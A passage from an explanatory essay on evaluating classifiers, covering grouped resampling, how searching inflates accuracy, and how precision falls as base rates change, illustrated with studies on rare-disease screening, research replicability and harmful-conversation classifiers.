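All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. Gracia's interval of 62 to 78 percent treats the 120 places as separate cases, but the same topic can appear in several years. His 85 successes include only 63 different topic names, or 59 after merging names for the same thing, so the interval is probably too narrow. The pitch study may have a similar problem, because its 120 management pitches come from only 17 journals. A model that recognises the typical subjects of certain journals would tend to be right or wrong on many pitches from the same journal at once.

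The remedy is to resample whole groups, such as topics or journals, and keep all the cases in each, instead of drawing individual cases. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, show how much difference this can make. They predict which language models will improve most if they generate many answers and a second model picks the best. Their 56 test cases are variants of six base models. When they held out and resampled individual variants, the rank correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.90, give or take 0.05. When they held out and resampled whole groups that shared a base model and a type of task, the correlation was still 0.90, but the margin grew to 0.13. Part of the increase may come from a harder prediction task, since holding out whole groups also changes what the predictor can learn from.

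The same study shows how precision can vary with the choice of k. In an earlier experiment with 32 variants, Zhang and Li compared the k variants predicted to improve most with the k that actually did. Average precision was 75 percent at k = 3, 90 percent at k = 5 and 88 percent at k = 10. They report all three figures in a table but give only the one for k = 5 in the introduction.

### Searching inflates overall accuracy too

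As defenders of precision at k can point out, these problems also affect overall accuracy. A team that tries ten models and reports the most accurate one overstates that model's accuracy, so judging models by all their predictions does not replace testing them on fresh data.

But the inflation is larger when k is small, because luck affects a small sample more. The standard deviation of an observed accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of predictions. The best of ten equally good methods exceeds the true rate by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. That excess is about 5 percentage points for methods with a true rate of 60 percent tested on 200 cases, and about 13 points for the 20 most confident predictions with a true rate of 80 percent. With 200 confident predictions, it would be about 4 points.

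Overall accuracy on a fixed test set uses every case, but accuracy at low coverage also depends on the cutoff and on how the team measures confidence. Each option gives the team another chance to get a good result by luck. Fixing k removes the choice of cutoff but not the choice of confidence measure.

A high true accuracy limits how much searching can inflate the measured accuracy, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. If the confident predictions in economics are really right 95 percent of the time, searching could have added at most 5 percentage points.

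The pitch study gives a rough idea of the effect on overall accuracy. The best model in each field averaged 64.5 percent, compared with 61 percent for all three models. Some of that difference is probably real, because the same model was best in six of the eight fields. Even if it were all luck, 3.5 points is less than the 5 points of precision lost to one wrong answer among 20 confident predictions.

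## What happens to precision when the population changes

A precision figure holds only for the population it was measured on, however large the sample. If positives are rarer in deployment than in the test set, precision falls, even if the model separates positives from negatives just as well.

### Precision as a function of the base rate

The formula used earlier to find the precision of a privacy attack is simpler in odds, the number of positives divided by the number of negatives. Suppose a population has P positives and N negatives. With TPR and FPR again standing for the true-positive and false-positive rates, the model flags P × TPR positives and N × FPR negatives. Dividing one by the other gives

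odds that a flagged case is positive = (P / N) × (TPR / FPR)

P/N is the odds before anyone looks at the score, and it depends only on the base rate. Statisticians call TPR/FPR the likelihood ratio.

In the 100-case example, a threshold of 0.90 flags nine of the 50 positives (18 percent) and one of the 50 negatives (2 percent), so the likelihood ratio is 9. At a base rate of 50 percent, the odds that a flagged case is positive are 9 times the starting odds of 1, which is a precision of 90 percent. With the same model and threshold but a base rate of 5 percent, the odds rise from 1/19 to 9/19, so 9 of every 28 flagged cases are positive, or 32 percent. At 1 percent, the odds rise from 1/99 to 1/11, a precision of 8 percent.

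Baygin and colleagues find that, with a likelihood ratio of 8, precision drops from 88.9 percent at a base rate of 50 percent to 0.8 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent.

Precision falls more steeply for an organisation that always selects the same number of cases. The table applies the example's three scores to 10,000 cases, of which the organisation can select 1,000.

| Base rate | Cases with a score of 0.90 | Precision among them | Precision in the top 1,000 |
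|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 520 | 69% | 47% |
| 5% | 280 | 32% | 13% |
| 1% | 216 | 8% | 3% |

As positives become rarer, fewer cases reach the old threshold, and the organisation has to select cases below it to fill its places. At a base rate of 5 percent, it fills 720 places with cases from the group with a score of 0.55, where the likelihood ratio is 1.2. About 6 percent of those 720 are positive, hardly more than the 5 percent expected in a random selection. At a base rate of 1 percent, there are only 100 positives, so precision in the top 1,000 can't exceed 10 percent.

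That ceiling explains a result in *A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data*, which resampled a model's predictions about simulated firms to produce different base rates and always selected the top 20 percent. Precision was 81 percent when a fifth of the firms were positive, but 4.9 percent when 1 percent were. AUROC stayed near 0.971. At a base rate of 1 percent, a list that long can have a precision of at most 5 percent, so the model's list contained about 98 percent of the positives, compared with 81 percent when a fifth of the firms were positive.

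### Rare diseases and harmful conversations

The program MendelScan searches British general practitioners' records for patients who may have an undiagnosed rare disease and passes them to clinicians for review. Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, tested 42 of its algorithms on about 40,000 patients with one of 34 diseases and two million randomly chosen patients. The typical algorithm wrongly flagged about one person in 29,000, and the median likelihood ratio was 1,167. Yet the median precision, adjusted to the general population, was 3.1 percent. For a disease that affects one person in 36,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,167 raises the odds that a flagged patient has it to only about 0.03.

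The precision figures had to be adjusted because the sample included every known patient with these diseases from a database of 24 million people, but only two million others. Without the adjustment, the algorithms would have looked far more precise than they would be in a clinic.

The adjusted precision is only as accurate as the base rate used to calculate it. The algorithm for Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, has a precision of 42 percent using published estimates of how common the disease is, but 11 percent using the share of patients in the database with a recorded diagnosis. Those two figures imply base rates that differ about sixfold. It isn't obvious which base rate is closer to the truth, since the records omit undiagnosed cases. Some patients counted as false positives may also be undiagnosed cases, which the program is meant to find.

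A precision of 3 percent may still be acceptable here. It means reviewing about 32 patients to find one true case, and the median algorithm flags fewer than four people per 100,000. But it finds only 3.8 percent of known cases. Many of the researchers work for Mendelian, the company that develops the program, and they say it still needs testing in real clinics.

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, present a classifier that helps teams review logged conversations with AI assistants. With its threshold set to flag 5 percent of safe requests, it catches 78.6 percent of harmful ones, more than any of the seven other models they tested, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 16. If 1 percent of requests were harmful, precision would be 14 percent, or roughly six false alarms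 for each harmful request caught. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose their own thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because the false-positive rate, like the share of harmful requests, may differ in use.

### Predicting which research claims replicate

In those worked examples, only the base rate changes. A competition run by the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that works on the reliability of research, shows what can happen when the kind of case changes too. Teams built automated systems to predict whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study with new data. Teams received details of the article, the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value for each claim, according to the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). They returned a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the claim was to replicate.

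The organisers judged the scores by Brier score, against a baseline of 0.25, which is the result of scoring every claim 0.5. The table combines results from all three rounds, which the organisers published in August 2026 in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. It uses each team's best set of scores.

| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top fifth of scores versus bottom fifth |
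|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 78% versus 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 61% versus 29% |

In round 1, claims replicated about half the time whether their scores were high or low, so the scores contained almost no information. Three earlier AI systems, described in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, had also failed to separate claims that replicate from claims that don't. For round 2, teams could train on the outcomes of round 1, and the results were much better.

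In Round 2, too, overall accuracy was modest but precision among the top picks was much higher. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint about the first two rounds, reports a median accuracy of 63 percent and a median AUROC of 0.66. For a score with that accuracy and a 55 percent base rate, the normal model described earlier would predict about 77 percent precision in the top fifth, almost exactly what the organisers found.

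The claims in the first two rounds came from a programme covering the social and behavioural sciences, while those in round 3 came from a project on health behaviour. The ranking still largely held in round 3, with a gap of 32 points between the top and bottom fifths, compared with 45 in round 2. But precision in the top fifth fell by 17 points, and the lower base rate explains less than half of that drop. In round 2, being in the top fifth multiplied the odds of replication by 2.9. At round 3's base rate of 46 percent, the same multiplier would give a precision of about 71 percent, or slightly less because the size of the list is fixed. The remaining 10 points or so must come from a weaker ranking at the top, or from chance.

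Calibration suffered more visibly, with the highest-scoring claims replicating much less often than their scores implied. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have anchored on the higher replication rates of earlier rounds. Anchoring can't fully explain the poor Brier scores. If calibrated predictions all become too high by d, the Brier score rises by d², so an error of 9 percentage points adds only 0.008. That increase could push a weak system just past 0.25, but several teams did considerably worse than the rest.

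Chance could account for much of the difference between rounds 2 and 3. Fifteen teams each scored 41 claims, making 615 predictions, of which the top fifth is 123. If these were independent, the 95 percent interval around 61 percent would run from about 52 to 70 percent. But they cover at most 41 different claims, and probably far fewer, since teams with similar systems tend to favour the same ones. In the extreme case where every team chose the same eight claims and five replicated, the interval would be 24 to 91 percent. The true uncertainty is somewhere between these two.

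The competition nonetheless weakens one objection to automated prediction of this kind. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* criticises an earlier model that its developers trained on 388 papers and then applied to more than 14,000, many from very different journals and subfields. The model relied on superficial features of the text, such as writing style, which vary between fields. That is a good reason to distrust a model on unfamiliar papers, but the round 3 systems kept some of their ranking ability on a new collection of claims. Their result is weaker evidence about the much larger jump from 388 selected papers to 14,000 others.

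### Correcting a measure for the base rate

If a classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, an evaluator can recalculate its precision for any base rate. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) extends this to every measure that depends on the four outcomes, because the two rates and the base rate together determine what share of cases falls into each outcome. The paper recommends setting the base rate to 50 percent when comparing results from populations with different base rates. Accuracy recalculated this way is balanced accuracy.

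One of their invented examples shows why this can matter. A model for predicting the properties of chemical compounds has a true-positive rate of 68 percent and a false-positive rate of 15 percent on 2,000 compounds. It then abstains on the half that fall outside its area of competence. On the other 1,000, its rates improve to 71 and 11 percent. But the base rate among these compounds is 90 percent, up from 60, and the model's Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between the yes-or-no predictions and the yes-or-no outcomes) falls from 0.52 to 0.38. If the base rate is set to 50 percent both before and after abstention, the coefficient rises from 0.54 to 0.61.

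Here precision is misleading in the opposite direction, because it overstates the improvement. It rises from 87 to 98 percent, but at a constant base rate of 50 percent it would rise only from 82 to 87 percent.

No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, and its algebra is sound. Van Calster and colleagues also found, across thousands of combinations of the two rates and the base rate, that balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, while the Matthews coefficient drops when positives are very rare or very common. The choice of a 50 percent base rate is harder to defend when someone has to use the model. Corrected to that base rate, an algorithm with MendelScan's median likelihood ratio would have a precision of 99.9 percent. That figure is fine for comparing it with another algorithm but isn't useful to a clinician, who would see a precision of about 3 percent.

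A more practical correction uses the base rates that users are likely to encounter. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* keeps the true-positive and false-positive rates fixed and recalculates precision for every base rate from 5 to 15 percent, the range its developers consider plausible in hospitals. They add that this doesn't replace testing the model on other groups of patients.

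That warning matters because the true-positive and false-positive rates often change. In simulations of six models, *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found that both rates varied strongly with the base rate. According to the published version, both fell as positives became rarer. This is probably because a model trained on fewer positives gives lower scores, so fewer cases pass any given threshold. Balanced accuracy was high only when the threshold suited the base rate. These results are consistent with Guesné and colleagues' algebra, which concerns one model with one threshold, but they mean that balanced accuracy can change when developers retrain a method for each population.

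An evaluator can correct the model's probabilities in the same way as its precision. If a model was calibrated in the old population and only the base rate has changed, then

new odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.90 from a population with a base rate of 50 percent becomes 0.32 when corrected for a base rate of 5 percent. The correction doesn't change the ranking, but without it a model that ranks well can look worthless. In the tax simulation, the model's average predicted risk was 6.2 percent when the true base rate was 1 percent. Its Brier score was 0.0136, worse than the 0.0099 from giving every firm a risk of 1 percent, although its AUROC was still 0.971.

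### Cases that nobody checks

Correcting for the base rate requires knowing the two rates, which become hard to measure once an organisation starts using a model. For example, if a model selects buildings for inspection, inspectors find out whether those buildings had violations, but not whether the others did. The organisation can therefore calculate precision from its own records, but not recall or accuracy.

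Suppose someone checks only the top ten cases in the 100-case example and finds nine positives. The other 90 could contain anywhere from zero to 90 positives, so recall could be anywhere from 9 to 100 percent. If the model calls those 90 negative, its accuracy could be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. Nor can anyone tell from these records whether a rival model would do better, because its top picks may include unchecked cases.

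The remedy is to also check a random sample of the unflagged cases. In the earlier population of 10,000 cases with a base rate of 5 percent, the model flags 280 cases and finds 90 positives. If reviewers check 300 of the 9,720 unflagged cases and find 13 positives, the 95 percent interval for the share of positives among the unflagged is 2.3 to 7.3 percent. This corresponds to about 220 to 710 missed positives and a recall of 11 to 29 percent, compared with a true recall of 18 percent. Checking the sample costs money. A lender, for example, can learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them.

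Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used a language model to flag possible suicide risk or self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's existing safety classifier had missed. To check for cases the language model had overlooked, clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000, without knowing which ones the model had flagged. Six involved suicide risk or self-harm. The model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so its precision was 6 out of 11, or 55 percent, at a base rate of 1 percent. If the base rate had been 50 percent and the model had flagged the same proportion of each group, its precision would have been 99 percent.

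The company that makes the chatbot carried out the study with two universities. Even after 600 careful readings, the estimates are uncertain because so few of the conversations were positive. The 95 percent interval is 54 to 100 percent for recall and about 23 to 83 percent for precision. The safety classifier missed one user's description of self-harm, which was written in a private code of shapes and colours. A search limited to conversations just below a threshold could easily miss a case like that, while a random sample has some chance of including it.

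Many evaluations check far fewer of the negatives. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, a hospital study of software that detects blood clots in the lungs, reviewers checked only 2.2 percent of the scans the software marked negative, or roughly 110 of about 5,000. Even if a random sample of 110 contained no missed clots, the true rate could be as high as about 2.7 percent, which would mean more than 130 missed patients, compared with 81 known ones. The researchers acknowledge that they may have undercounted missed cases and say that reviewing every scan wasn't feasible.

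Reviewers can save effort by checking a larger share of the flagged cases than of the unflagged ones and then weighting the results. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) samples 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged AI conversations for each type of harm. For harassment, which has a base rate of 0.88 percent, each unflagged conversation counts about 22 times as much as a flagged one. The weighting removes the bias from oversampling, but one or two positives among the 1,000 unflagged conversations can change the result a lot.

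### Which measures carry over

Precision carries over worst, since it can fall from 90 to 8 percent without any change in the model.

Lift, an alternative to precision, accounts for the base rate by dividing precision by it, but its maximum still falls as the base rate rises. Kumar, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* that their model for picking start-up founders is 9.8 to 11.1 times as precise as random choice, at base rates of 7 to 9 percent. A lift of 10 is impossible at a base rate of 20 percent, where the maximum is 5. At a base rate of 1 percent, the same true and false positive rates would give a lift of about 35 but a precision of only about 35 percent, compared with roughly 80 percent in the study.

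Lift is steadier when an organisation selects a fixed share of cases and positives are rare in both populations. In the example with 1,000 places, lift rises from 1.8 to 2.7 as the base rate drops from 50 to 5 percent, but only to 2.8 at 1 percent. In the replication challenge, rounds 2 and 3 had similar base rates, and lift fell only from 1.4 to 1.3.

If positives and negatives each keep the same distribution of scores, a change in the base rate does not affect AUROC or the true positive and false positive rates at a stated threshold. The two rates are more useful because readers can convert them into precision, whereas AUROC is a poor measure of performance at the top of the ranking, as in the drug-screening study.

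Any of these measures can mislead when the kinds of cases change. Kumar and colleagues count a founder as successful if the founder's company reached a value or funding of more than $500 million, and as unsuccessful if it raised between $100,000 and $4 million. Companies in between seem to be missing from the data. A real investor would meet many of them, and they are probably harder to tell apart from the successes. If so, the false-positive rate would rise, and correcting for the base rate could not reveal the increase.

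The two rates are also useful for a new population only if the original sample had many negatives. In the 100-case example, the false-positive rate of 2 percent comes from one false positive among 50 negatives, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 10.6 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, precision could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 78 percent, even if the true-positive rate were known exactly.
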